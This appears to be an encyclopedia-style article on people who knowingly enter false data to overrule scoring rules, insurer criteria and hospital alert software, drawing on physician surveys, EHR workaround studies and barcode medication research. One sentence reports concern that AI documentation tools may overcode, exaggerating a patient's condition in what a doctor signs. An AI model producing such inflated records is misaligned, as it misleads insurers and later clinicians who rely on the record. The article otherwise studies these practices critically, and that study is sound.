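# Well-meaning users who enter false data to overrule a model they think is wrong

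## What it means to overrule a model by entering false data

People who use a model sometimes enter data they know is false so that it will give the result they think is right. For example, someone with diabetes who thinks their automated insulin pump is giving too little insulin may report a snack they haven't eaten, because the pump gives more when its wearer reports carbohydrates. "Model" here means anything that turns the data someone enters into a recommendation or decision, whether it is a points table written by a committee or a neural network.

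A false input of this kind is well-meaning if it meets three tests:

- The user knows that the entry is untrue.
- The user makes it in order to change the model's output.
- The user does this chiefly to help the person whose case it is, or to serve the purpose of the work, and not for private gain.

(The pump wearer does gain from the invented snack, of course, but the gain is better-controlled blood sugar, which is what the pump is for.)

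Users who overrule a model this way know that the data they enter is false, whereas a nurse who mistypes a patient's weight believes the entry is correct. The distinction is harder to draw when a form asks for a judgement. A doctor who changes a patient's pain from "moderate" to "severe" may half believe the new answer, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is a generous reading or an untruth. The clearest evidence is a user's admission, or a log showing that someone changed an answer just after seeing the score.

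The purpose of the entry matters too. A clerk who invents a date of birth because the form requires one is not trying to change a recommendation, although the false date may do much the same damage to the data.

Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. A loan officer who inflates applicants' incomes to earn commission is committing self-interested fraud. An outsider who adds corrupted records to a model's training data to make it fail is carrying out a hostile attack. Many real cases are mixed. A doctor who exaggerates symptoms so that an insurer will cover a treatment may want to help the patient, but also gets paid for the treatment. Most of what researchers know about motives comes from users' own accounts, so claims of good intentions deserve some suspicion.

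An open override leaves the inputs true and records the disagreement, as when a doctor clicks past a warning, gives a reason and prescribes anyway. Many organisations officially allow this through an override button, an exception request or an appeal. A false input gets the same result for the patient or client, but it leaves a record that looks as if the user agreed with the model. After a false meal entry, for example, an insulin pump's history shows a meal followed by a suitable dose.

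### How a model uses what people enter

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg describe an imaginary parole system that estimates how likely a prisoner is to be rearrested after release. It uses prior arrests, prior employment, gang affiliation and behaviour in prison, each of which is a *feature*. To build the formula that combines these features, developers use the records of earlier prisoners, which show both their features and whether they were rearrested. That recorded outcome, which the model learns to predict, is the *label*.

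To turn an estimate into a decision, the parole board needs a *cut-off*. Suppose it releases anyone whose estimated chance of rearrest is below 30%. It would then release a prisoner at 29% but not one at 31%, though the two are nearly identical. Changing the decision takes the least falsification near the cut-off, where a small change to one feature can be enough. If the software logs each time the board accepts or rejects a recommendation, those logs are *feedback data*, which developers may use to judge how well the model works or to train its next version.

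In a fixed scoring rule, a committee decides how many points each answer is worth. The rule has features and usually a cut-off, but no labels, because nobody trained it. A false entry can still flip the rule's decision, but it affects later versions only if someone uses the old records to revise the rule.

Cofone and Strandburg point to three places where the parole system can come apart from what the board actually wants to know:

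- The data may misdescribe the prisoner. Someone may have mistyped the number of arrests, a government database may lack informal jobs, and "good behaviour" may be a guard's biased opinion.
- The formula may misjudge the individual even when the data are right, since it only estimates a probability from other people's histories.
- The label may be the wrong thing to predict. The board cares about violent crime, but the developers have data on rearrest, and only for people whom a board released and the police then caught. Rearrests for violent offences are rare enough that a model has trouble learning to predict them.

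A user who thinks the model is wrong might be objecting to its data, its formula or its choice of label. If the data are wrong, the honest remedy is to correct them. If the formula is bad or the label is badly chosen, false data may compensate in one case, but they make the description of the person less accurate and leave the fault in place for the next case.

### Workarounds, bad records and discretion

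Sociologists described most of this behaviour well before machine learning was common. Les Gasser studied everyday computing in organisations in the early 1980s and published the results in 1986 as *The Integration of Computing and Routine Work*. According to *A chronology of definitions*, a book chapter on the history of the subject, Gasser started from the fact that each task depends on many other people's work, and that what a task needs often arrives late, in short supply or in the wrong form. Gasser called this "resource slip". Workers could respond by *fitting* (changing the system or the job to match them better), *augmenting* (doing extra work to make up the difference) or *working around* (deliberately using the computer in ways its designers had not intended, or avoiding it).

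Adjusting the data was one kind of workaround. Workers who knew that the correct figures would produce a useless result entered figures that produced a usable one. On this account, the false entry is a fairly ordinary kind of repair, though not necessarily a good one. Gasser's picture of linked tasks suggests one way it could go wrong, since the people who do later tasks receive the adjusted figures and may not know that anyone adjusted them.

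Later researchers made *workaround* the general term. In healthcare, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, combine two earlier definitions to describe workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow" that depart from rules, workflow regulations or the intentions of the system's designers. They acknowledge, however, that some workarounds become routine. Most workarounds involve nothing untrue. For example, a nurse may jot notes on paper and type them up later. But one example they take from earlier research exactly fits the narrower practice of entering false data to overrule a model. In it, physicians order a drug they know is wrong so that the alert will suggest the right one.

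Entering false data is one of several ways people work around a business process. Outmazgin and Soffer distinguished six types of workaround in a 2013 study based on 25 interviews across five case studies (also summarised in *A chronology of definitions*). One type is creating fictitious records, and another is changing information after the fact. Others include skipping steps and doing work that belongs to someone else's role.

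Harold Garfinkel encountered the problem as a frustrated user of other people's records. His *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), the German translation of a 1967 chapter on "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records, describes an attempt to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The research team went through 661 cases and found that the files gave the patient's sex almost every time and age in 91% of cases, but occupation in only 39%. The clinic's managers also knew and worried about such gaps, but every attempt at reform failed.

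Garfinkel argued that the staff kept bad records because they were doing their jobs properly, as they understood them. Collecting information takes time, and frank records can put careers and the clinic at risk. If management ranks record-keeping above duties that the staff think are more important, the staff may complain, but Garfinkel thought they were more likely to develop hidden reporting practices that protect those duties and keep management conveniently misinformed.

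Garfinkel imagines a case that comes especially close to well-meaning falsification. A clinician must answer a question "yes" or "no" but knows the case well enough to see that either answer would distort it. A note in the margin might help, but the problem arises with so many questions and patients that the clinician would be writing notes all day. Wanting to be useful, the clinician follows the form and misdescribes the case, perhaps knowingly and with some annoyance. This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happened. The clinician also has no score to influence and distorts the case by obeying the form, whereas the pump wearer picks an answer knowing what the device will do with it.

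The chapter mainly argues that a researcher reads a file *actuarially*, as a set of standard facts that mean the same thing in every case, while the clinic's staff assembled it for someone who might later ask whether they had treated the patient as they should. The patchy files made sense for that purpose. Anyone who trains a model on such records reads them as the researcher does, and will take as plain fact an entry that its author wrote for another use. Ginsberg, a psychologist who draws on Garfinkel in a letter to a psychiatric journal, extends the point to those who pay for care. Ginsberg regards distorted records as short-sighted adaptations to the care environment, and wants payers and accrediting bodies to anticipate how their demands for data will affect the people who supply it.

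The last source for this idea is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Lipsky argued that these officials always have some discretion, because people's situations are too varied for any rulebook and there is never enough time or money to do everything the rules require. Their habits of sorting, delaying and making exceptions add up to the policy the public experiences. A scoring model takes away part of this discretion by fixing how the facts lead to a decision, but officials who still fill in the form keep some of it because they choose what to enter.

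Lipsky warned that officials who can bend a rule for a client in need can also bend it for clients they like, or for those most likely to make the programme look successful. The same worry applies to false inputs. A caseworker who enters false data to spare a deserving client a bad score may not do the same for an equally deserving client who is rude or never comes to the office.

### When gaming does harm

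*Gaming* a model means changing the data it is given in order to change its output, whatever the motive. Organisations often cite the danger of gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret. Cofone and Strandburg dispute that argument and judge gaming by its effects instead of its motives. They argue that gaming is socially harmful only when it makes a measure less informative about the decision maker's underlying goals.

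Some strategic behaviour is easy to accept. A person who learns that lenders reward prompt payment, and starts paying bills on time to get a loan, has probably become a better borrower. Cofone and Strandburg also allow that an outright lie can be acceptable. In their parole example, a prisoner conceals a drug addiction, and the model wrongly predicts that the prisoner won't be rearrested. If the policy aims only to keep violent people in prison, and this prisoner isn't violent, the lie has corrected a mistake caused by predicting rearrest instead of violence. They concede that this is the more controversial part of their view.

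Cofone and Strandburg's test concerns the people whom a model judges, so it isn't a general defence of well-meaning falsification. They treat false reporting as a minor problem in practice, because those people rarely record the data themselves and a decision maker can check their claims against third parties. Doctors and caseworkers are often those third parties. They fill in the form, and the organisation relies on them to catch other people's lies. So the main reason for thinking false inputs are rare has little force when a professional enters them.

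The result of the test also depends on how good the user's judgement is. Suppose an agency offers home help to anyone who scores 50 or more. Two hundred people pass, of whom 160 need the help. Another hundred score just under 50, and 20 of those need it too. If caseworkers can pick out exactly those 20 and raise their scores to 50 with an invented answer, 180 of the 220 people who now pass need the help. That is 82%, up from 80%, so the score has become slightly more informative. If equally well-meaning caseworkers can't really tell who needs help, and raise the scores of 50 of the hundred more or less at random, they will bring in about 10 people who need it and 40 who don't. The share falls to 170 out of 250, or 68%.

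Cofone and Strandburg measure informativeness against the decision maker's goals, but they warn that decision makers have private interests that match society's only imperfectly. An insurer's rule may refuse a treatment because the insurer wants to spend less. A doctor who gets around the rule makes it work worse for the insurer and possibly better for the patient, and the test doesn't determine which of these matters more.

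Even the caseworkers with perfect judgement leave 20 invented answers in the agency's files, perhaps that a client can't climb stairs. The score is now slightly better for identifying the right people, but the answers about stairs are less accurate. An official who uses the files to plan stairlifts will order too many, and a developer who trains a new model on them will include 20 clients recorded as having a disability they don't have.

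## Doctors who misreport symptoms to insurers

Health insurers in the United States often won't pay for a treatment until they have checked that the patient needs it and the policy covers it. This check is called *utilisation review*, or *prior authorisation* if it comes before the treatment. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do the paperwork, describes the usual steps. The clinic sends the insurer a request, and the insurer's nurse compares it with a list of clinical criteria. The nurse can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. If the insurer refuses, the clinic can appeal to an independent reviewer and then to an outside body.

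Insurers' coverage criteria are traditionally fixed rules rather than a trained model. An insurer might cover a colonoscopy to investigate rectal bleeding, for example, but refuse one to a patient without symptoms. The reviewer doesn't examine the patient, so the decision depends heavily on what the doctor reports.

A doctor can sometimes change an insurer's decision without writing anything untrue, by choosing which of the possible diagnoses to code. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose two most likely diagnoses are fairly harmless and have a combined probability of 70%, with the other 30% spread over more dangerous conditions. If the insurer's rule takes every possibility into account, it puts the patient's risk at 5.57% and the insurer approves the request. If the doctor's office codes only the harmless diagnoses, the insurer refuses the request. Coding only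 the serious ones would raise the estimated risk to about 18%.

### How many doctors do it

The best-known survey is Wynia and colleagues' *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (2000). In 1998 they asked a random national sample of 1,124 practising doctors about three tactics for getting insurers to cover care that patients needed: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting signs or symptoms that the patient didn't have. Of the 720 doctors (64%) who replied, 39% had used at least one of these tactics "sometimes" or more often in the previous year.

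Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment* reports that the most common tactic, used by 28% of doctors, was exaggerating the severity of a patient's condition to keep them from being sent home from hospital too early. Another 24% had changed diagnosis codes, and 10% had reported symptoms that didn't exist. These shares add up to 62%, well above the 39% who used any tactic, so many doctors must have used more than one. Only reporting nonexistent symptoms is always plainly false, since severity is partly a matter of judgement and a patient may fit several diagnoses. However, the 39% leaves out doctors who used the tactics "rarely". An earlier conference report, Relias Media's *AMA: Many physicians deceive third-party payers*, says that only 28% had never used any of them, which means about a third had done so rarely.

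Wynia and colleagues compared doctors who used these tactics with those who rarely or never did. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of using them were 3.7 times as high among doctors who thought that "gaming the system" was necessary for high-quality care. They were 2.4 times as high among doctors whose patients had asked them to deceive an insurer, and 1.7 times as high among those who felt they had too little time with patients. Doctors with many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, also used the tactics more. Worry about prosecution for fraud made no detectable difference.

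According to California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS: One-Third Lie to Insurers to Help Patients*, 29% of doctors thought gaming the system was necessary, and 37% said that patients asked them to deceive insurers at least sometimes. It isn't clear whether this belief and these requests lead doctors to misreport symptoms or result from it. Doctors who already misreport symptoms may come to believe that they have to, and patients may be more willing to ask a doctor who seems likely to agree.

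In *Lying for patients*, Freeman, Rathore and colleagues (1999) studied how doctors' approval of deception depends on what is at stake. They gave internists six cases. In each, a colleague was thinking of deceiving an insurer to get a patient treated, and the internists had to say whether the colleague should do it (Apgar 2000, *Is Lying to Insurance Companies Acceptable?*).

| What the patient needed | Doctors who approved of deception |
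|---|---|
| Coronary bypass surgery | 57.7% |
| Surgery to restore blood flow through an artery | 56.2% |
| Intravenous pain medication and nutrition | 47.5% |
| Screening mammogram | 34.8% |
| Emergency psychiatric referral | 32.1% |
| Cosmetic nose surgery | 2.5% |

Approval roughly followed medical severity, although oddly it was slightly higher for a routine mammogram than for a psychiatric emergency. Just over a quarter of the doctors rejected deception in every case, and 13.6% accepted it in every case except the nose surgery. Approval was higher in areas where managed care, with its tighter limits on treatment, was more common. However, Freeman and colleagues could analyse replies from only 169 of the 602 doctors they selected. It is also easier to approve of a colleague's lie in a hypothetical case than to tell one.

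### What they enter, and why

For a Yale medical thesis, *When and Why Physicians Deceive*, Geist (2003) interviewed 24 doctors around New Haven, Connecticut. Almost all admitted to deceiving insurers, most only occasionally, though their estimates for the past year ranged from none to well over 200 times.

One surgeon described health plans that wouldn't pay for an operating room unless a tumour measured about 3 cm. The surgeon thought it unsafe to remove a 2.5 cm tumour in the office, so he or she recorded it as 3 cm. Small changes like this near a cut-off are easy to make and hard to detect. An oncologist wanted to give a drug that prevents a dangerous fall in white blood cells after chemotherapy, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, would pay for it only from the second treatment. The oncologist was sure the fall would come after the first treatment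 too, and reported it as having already happened. A psychiatrist reported symptoms that a patient no longer had but would have again if treatment stopped.

Sometimes the insurer's own staff help. A doctor told the magazine *Medical Economics* about spending 45 minutes trying to get a CT scan approved, until the clerk said that "headache" would do, "so that's what we settled on."

Some doctors Geist interviewed misreported for other reasons. A paediatrician avoided recording asthma until a child had been in intensive care, because the word might later keep the child out of the armed forces or make life insurance hard to get. Another doctor, facing an audit that could lead to a fine, filled in missing tumour locations with the most common one. The doctors talked much less about raising their own income than about getting patients covered, but Geist points out that they may not have revealed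 their worst deceptions.

Self-reports are good evidence that the practice exists and isn't confined to a few dishonest doctors, but much weaker evidence of how many false claims reach insurers. Wynia's 39% is a share of doctors, not claims, and "sometimes" could mean twice a year or twice a week. Many doctors would hesitate to admit to something that could count as fraud, and Karen Donelan of the Harvard School of Public Health called the figure "probably an underestimate" in the California Healthline report. The survey results also can't be used to separate well-meaning doctors from the rest, because the wording of the questions presupposed a good motive. Doctors were asked about manipulation to get patients "needed" care, and they decided for themselves what was needed.

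Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz (2016), in *Revealed Opportunism*, studied an Israeli health plan that restricted access to some blood pressure drugs. Cheap drugs called ACE inhibitors give some patients a persistent cough. The plan paid for a more expensive type, called ARBs, if patients met certain criteria, mainly having had side effects from an ACE inhibitor. It dropped the rule in stages as cheap generic ARBs arrived, and the last restrictions ended in 2011. Among patients who had already taken ACE inhibitors for at least a year, recorded side effects fell from 5.4 per 1,000 in 2008 to 1.9 in 2012. The drop looks suspicious because the cough rarely first appears after a year of treatment.

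But honest doctors could have produced much the same pattern. Other studies have found a cough or narrowed airways in 1% to 39% of patients on these drugs, so the doctors were probably leaving most cases out of the records even while the rule was in force. The rule gave them a reason to record real coughs, and they may have stopped recording them once it ended. Among new patients, the rate also began to fall in 2008, before the plan lifted any restriction.

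If doctors did invent coughs, they probably weren't helping their patients much. ARBs are no better than ACE inhibitors at treating high blood pressure, but comments on the requests suggested that some doctors thought they were. A doctor who invented a cough for that reason would have got the patient a more expensive drug and made the cheaper one look worse in the records.

### Whether it is wrong

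Many doctors who misreport symptoms to insurers see themselves as the patient's advocate. The American Academy of Family Physicians reported that Wynia and colleagues suggested some regard it as a "covert" form of advocacy and even a professional obligation. John Fung, a transplant surgeon who admitted to it, pointed out that it is doctors who risk fines and prison, and said, "We do it for the patients." Some evidence suggests that insurers' refusals are often mistaken. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that privately run Medicare plans overturned nearly 82% of the refusals that people appealed. However, few people appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases.

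Wynia told American Medical News (2005) that the public was "unperturbed" by the survey and that many people cheered the doctors on. A survey of prospective jurors suggests less enthusiasm, since only 26% thought a doctor should mislead an insurer to get care paid for (UChicago Medicine, *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers*, 2003).

One objection is that lying is wrong. A commentary published with the Israeli study cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who counts a statement as a lie if the speaker intends it to mislead. By that definition, a misleading entry is still a lie if the doctor calls it "spin" or stretching the truth, as Geist's doctors often did. Picking only true diagnosis codes to give a false impression might also count as lying. The commentary also raises the practical worry that insurers who suspect doctors of lying will respond with more checks.

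Insurers spread the cost of inflated claims over everyone who pays premiums, so it's easy to feel that nobody has lost anything. *How to Exercise Integrity in Medical Billing* discusses a test from the philosopher Heath, in which doctors imagine having to justify an inflated claim to one patient who must pay all of it. The test works well against a surgeon who starts an operation at 6:59 a.m. to bill more. It is less decisive against the surgeon in the 2.5 cm tumour case, who might be willing to defend the expense to that patient.

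Geist raises a fairness problem that seems harder to answer. Patients get the extra care only if their doctor is willing to lie, so equally ill patients of more scrupulous doctors go without. Each hidden exception also removes a reason to change the rule, so Geist thinks secret deception protects the system these doctors object to. Geist also thinks integrity requires them to be open about what they are doing.

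The false entry may also stay in the patient's medical record. A later doctor who reads about rectal bleeding that never happened could order tests to find its cause, and researchers who study old charts will count the bleeding as a real symptom.

Insurers say doctors have an honest alternative. In reply to Wynia's survey, Laura Diamond, speaking for a healthcare trade association, said doctors could discuss a case with the plan's medical director. Freeman and colleagues wanted broader appeals, and Werner later ran an experiment on whether the difficulty of appealing affects doctors' willingness to deceive. The argument for lying is strongest when a patient is in serious danger and an appeal would take too long, and much weaker for a routine test or a preferred brand of inhaler, where the patient can usually wait for an answer.

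### AI on both sides

Insurers now use AI for part of this work. State insurance regulators surveyed 93 companies, counting even fairly simple statistical formulas as AI (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). For individual health plans, 52 companies were using or considering AI to approve requests, and 9 to deny them. Mello and colleagues report that 37% were already using it for prior authorisation. Insurers often say that a medical professional makes the final decision to refuse, but Mello and colleagues warn that a reviewer who starts from an AI summary may not judge the case independently.

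Some of the companies also use AI to scan medical records for evidence that a patient meets the criteria, or to look for fraud before they approve a request. This could make lying harder. It could also make the lies more damaging, because a doctor who ticks a false box on a form would have to add the false symptom to the patient's chart too, in case software checks it.

In January 2026 traditional Medicare, which had mostly avoided prior authorisation, began an AI-assisted trial of it in six states, for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who had been getting spinal injections for back pain every quarter for several years. The rancher now needed approval, and the clinic asked for an extra visit, two and a half hours' drive each way. According to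 the rancher, the visit's only purpose was to report again on a form how the patient was feeling. Senator Cantwell's office reported in April that one hospital system in Washington state was waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for answers. In Texas the programme approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

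Doctors also use AI, mostly to gather records, fill in forms and draft appeals. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, found that three language models wrote letters with accurate diagnoses and good medical arguments, but often left out administrative details such as billing codes. Insurers complain that doctors' documentation tools may encourage overcoding, or recording more than the case justifies, according to Becker's *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization*. If software exaggerates a patient's condition and the doctor signs without noticing, the insurer receives the same false information as if the doctor had lied.

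The pressures that went with misreporting in Wynia's survey are still there. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2025 survey of 1,000 doctors, the average doctor completed 40 prior authorization requests a week, which took 13 hours of doctors' and staff time. Nearly a third said that insurers often or always refused, and six in ten were concerned that AI might increase refusals. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports denial rates from 2% to 25% in 2025, depending on the insurer. But the AMA's published results don't cover misreporting, and no recent survey appears to have measured it, so it is unclear whether doctors lie to insurers more or less than they did in 1998.

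## Invented entries in hospital ordering and record systems

Some doctors misreport symptoms to insurers that may refuse to pay. Hospital staff also make false entries in their own hospital's software, usually because a screen won't let them order a test, prescribe a drug or finish a record. These screens mostly use fixed rules written by people, not trained models, and some rules only check that a box isn't empty.

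### How software blocks an order

A doctor ordering a test or a drug on a computer may have to fill in a *required field* before the order can continue. The software then checks the entries, and often the rest of the patient's record, against a rule. If the order breaks the rule, an *alert* appears. The doctor can usually click past an ordinary alert, sometimes after giving a reason. A *hard stop* is an alert the doctor can't click past. The doctor has to change the order, get someone with authority to approve it, or change whichever entry caused the stop. Changing the entry may well be quickest, and the software often can't distinguish a corrected entry from an invented one.

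Emergency doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used software of this kind to order CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels, for patients who might have a blood clot in the lungs. Ridley, in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, describes how it checked each order:

- The doctor entered facts about the patient, and the software turned them into a Wells score, a points-based estimate of how likely a clot was.
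- If the score was high, the order went through.
- If the score was low, the software looked at what the doctor had entered for the D-dimer test, a blood test that usually gives a high result when there is a clot. An elevated result let the order through.
- If the doctor entered a normal result, the software advised against the scan.
- If the doctor entered no result, the software advised ordering the test or waiting for it.

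Doctors had to type in the D-dimer result themselves, although the laboratory already had it on file. A doctor who entered "elevated" for a low-risk patient with a normal result could place the order without seeing any advice against it.

This seems to have been an alert that doctors could override. Diagnostic Imaging describes a later study, by researchers from Brigham and two other Boston institutions, of 2,993 such scans between January 2011 and August 2013. Doctors had overridden the software in about a fifth of cases. According to NEJM Journal Watch, these were 589 low-risk patients who had the scan despite a normal D-dimer result or no D-dimer test. So a doctor could get a scan without lying, and a false entry mainly saved the trouble of dealing with the alert.

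Doctors don't always use an official opt-out when they have one. Washington University in St. Louis (2018) reviewed a study of similar software in which emergency doctors opted out in only 11 of 404 eligible cases, but in 26.7% of cases either didn't finish the risk calculation or didn't follow its advice.

### Wrong blood-test results in Boston

Doctors' entries in the D-dimer field could be checked against the laboratory's results. *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (Gupta, Raja and colleagues, 2014) compared the two for the 1,296 patients for whom Brigham's emergency doctors ordered the scan in 2011. The doctors had entered the result accurately for 1,175 patients (90.7%). Of the 121 wrong entries, 66 did not affect the ordering process, and 55 (4.2% of all patients) spared the doctor an alert.

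Ridley reports that in 15 of the 55 orders, the doctor entered an elevated result although the laboratory had already reported a normal one. In the other 40, the doctor stated that nobody had ordered the test, but the laboratory returned a normal result. These doctors may still have seen a message recommending the test, but they avoided the advice against scanning. Doctors later cancelled 21 of the 55 orders. The other 34 patients had the scan, and none had a clot.

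The comparison shows that an entry was wrong but not why, so the 4.2% doesn't measure lying. Anurag Gupta, the lead author, told Ridley that the study's design didn't allow the team to assess motives. A doctor may have made an honest mistake, such as misreading a result on a busy shift or not knowing that a colleague had already sent blood to the laboratory. Doctors made 43 of the 121 wrong entries before a result was available to copy. The cancelled orders also fit honest mistakes, since a doctor who later noticed the normal result would have had good reason to cancel the scan. The entries most likely to be lies are the 15 of "elevated" made when a normal result was already on file, and they amount to only 1.2% of patients.

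But 4.2% could also underestimate gaming. The laboratory could confirm only one of the doctor's entries. The Wells score adds 3 points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis. A patient needs more than 4 points to count as high-risk, so a generous opinion can easily put a patient over that threshold, and no laboratory result will expose it. The 1,296 patients also include those at high risk, whose doctors had no reason to enter anything false. Among patients for whom an honest entry would have set off an alert, the share with an alert-avoiding error must have been higher than 4.2%, though the published figures don't show how much higher. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support Ridley's headline that doctors "aren't gaming" the software.

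The 34 clear scans suggest that the rule was right about these patients, but the sample is small. If one such patient in twenty had a clot, 34 scans in a row would still be clear about one time in six. Doctors who openly disregarded similar software elsewhere often had good reason to worry. Among hospital inpatients, Sharma and colleagues found clots in 14.2% of scans that doctors ordered against the software's advice, compared with 18.3% when they followed it (AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA*). Those patients may have been sicker than the ones in Brigham's emergency department, so their results don't show that the 55 wrong entries were justified.

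Gupta and Raja suggested linking the ordering software more closely to the medical record, so that doctors wouldn't have to enter the same data twice. Filling in the D-dimer result automatically would prevent both mistakes and lies about it. A doctor who disagreed with the rule could still distort an answer that nobody can check, such as their opinion of which diagnosis is most likely.

A log of changed answers would be better evidence of intent, but hospital software doesn't always keep one. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about blood-thinning drugs, in which doctors changed their order after 83 of 243 alerts. The researchers discovered that the record kept only the final order, not the one that had set off the alert, and had to redesign how it captured data.

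### Made-up answers in Dutch hospitals

Interviews give a better idea of why people make false entries, though not of how often. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) examined the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital more than two years after it had introduced a new record system. The researchers held 17 interviews, watched six people use the software, and found 11 workarounds that had outlasted the settling-in period, one of which was entering incorrect data.

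A doctor described a pop-up warning that a patient's medication needed extra attention. The doctor had seen the same pop-up for the same patient four weeks earlier, but couldn't prescribe anything without entering new data. "You are just going to make it up," the doctor said, because "you just want to get on". The doctor also thought such entries could create a false sense of safety. Anyone who reads the record later will assume somebody checked the patient's medication again.

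A nurse described emptying a patient's catheter bag at 11 p.m. and recording the time as 9.59 p.m. The software closed each day's record at 10 p.m., so a later time would have distorted that day's data and set off other warnings. The nurse thought an hour or so made no difference to the patient. In a way, the false time made the record more accurate, because it put the entry in the day where the nurse thought it belonged.

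Boonstra and colleagues heard about these two entries in interviews and didn't see anyone make one. Only one doctor and one nurse mentioned the practice, which could mean that it was rare or that others preferred not to admit it. The researchers did watch two doctors do something similar. The software let doctors order tests only after they had clicked a button to start the patient's visit, which was meant to prevent orders for tests or drugs before the patient arrived. The two doctors wanted to order blood tests ahead of time, so they started the visit early. Orders also started the billing process, so a patient who never came could be billed for tests that nobody had done.

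Blijleven and colleagues provide more direct evidence from about 200 hours of video recorded at a Dutch university hospital. Staff typed "x" in required fields when they didn't know the answer, and picked the nearest diagnosis on the list when the right one wasn't there. One doctor wanted a patient to take 3.75 mg of the steroid prednisone a day, or one and a half 2.5 mg tablets, but the software offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg. The doctor ordered 2.5 mg and typed the correct dose into several comment boxes. The doctor was "one hundred percent sure" that this would eventually lead to a medication error, because a colleague might read the order and miss the comments.

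These staff were working around a form that had no place for the correct answer, not trying to change a recommendation. The doctor with the prednisone order tried hard to make the truth visible. The prednisone problem turned out to stem from hospital policy, which limited the menu to what the hospital pharmacy had in stock.

### Barcode scans that misdescribe what happened

In many hospitals, nurses scan a barcode on the drug and another on the patient's wristband before giving the drug. The software compares them with the doctor's order and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time seems wrong. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and record a reason.

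In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, including crinkled labels, failing batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed. Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted and 4.2% of the patients. Both percentages count open overrides, not false entries.

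Several of the 15 workarounds do put something untrue in the record:

- Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead. The software then recorded a bedside check that hadn't taken place.
- Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package once. They assumed that the packages were identical, which wasn't always true.
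- Some charted a full dose when they had given only part of it. For example, a nurse might give 4 mg of morphine from a 10 mg syringe, as the doctor had ordered, but leave the chart showing 10 mg because it took extra steps to correct it.
- Some charted a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it.

The morphine entry could make the next nurse or doctor think the patient had received two and a half times the real dose. Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how often nurses did any of these things, or how many patients were harmed. But they had evidence that the checks were useful. Over one year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient. A nurse who scans a barcode on the doorjamb loses much of that protection.

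Later writers sometimes confuse this research with a study that Koppel had published three years earlier, *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005). That study examined the software that doctors at one teaching hospital used to order drugs, and identified 22 types of medication error risk. The examples are mostly problems with the software, such as displays that made it hard to see all of a patient's drugs together, and ordering formats so inflexible that they produced wrong orders. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) wrongly describes these as 22 types of workaround that staff used to bypass safety features. Koppel's count of workarounds, which is 15, comes from the barcode study.

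### Saving time or protecting the patient

Koppel and colleagues concluded that most of the barcode workarounds were attempts to save time, but sometimes staff thought the rule was wrong for the patient in front of them. A nurse may not want to wake a patient just to scan a wristband, or may think an urgent drug can't wait until a faulty scanner is working again.

These motives call for different remedies. Faster equipment and fewer repeated questions would remove most of the reason for inventing answers to save time. They wouldn't help a nurse who thinks the patient needs something the rule forbids. That nurse needs a better rule or an open way to depart from it. The hospital can also learn what to correct from the reasons people give for overrides.

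It isn't always possible to tell whether users entered false data because they disagreed with the system or because they wanted to save time. The Dutch doctor who made up data wanted to get on with the work, but also seems to have thought it pointless to answer the same question again after four weeks. A doctor in Boston who falsely entered "elevated" might have been sure that the patient had a clot, or too busy to read another alert.

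*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that the extra steps still slow staff down, although some users found barcodes quicker than paper. It also lists many of the problems Koppel found, such as unusable barcodes and equipment that doesn't fit how people work. A 2025 article by Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, *I know I shouldn't but …*, refers in its title to the "inevitable tension" of using workarounds to be a good nurse.

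The case for getting around a rule is strongest when a hard stop delays urgent treatment. Ye and Bronstein report that some emergency departments required a pharmacist to authorise certain drugs, which caused dangerous delays and harmed patients. The hospitals then added an emergency override. Given the mistake about Koppel, their account needs checking against the original reports, but such a rule could plausibly cause harm, especially overnight.

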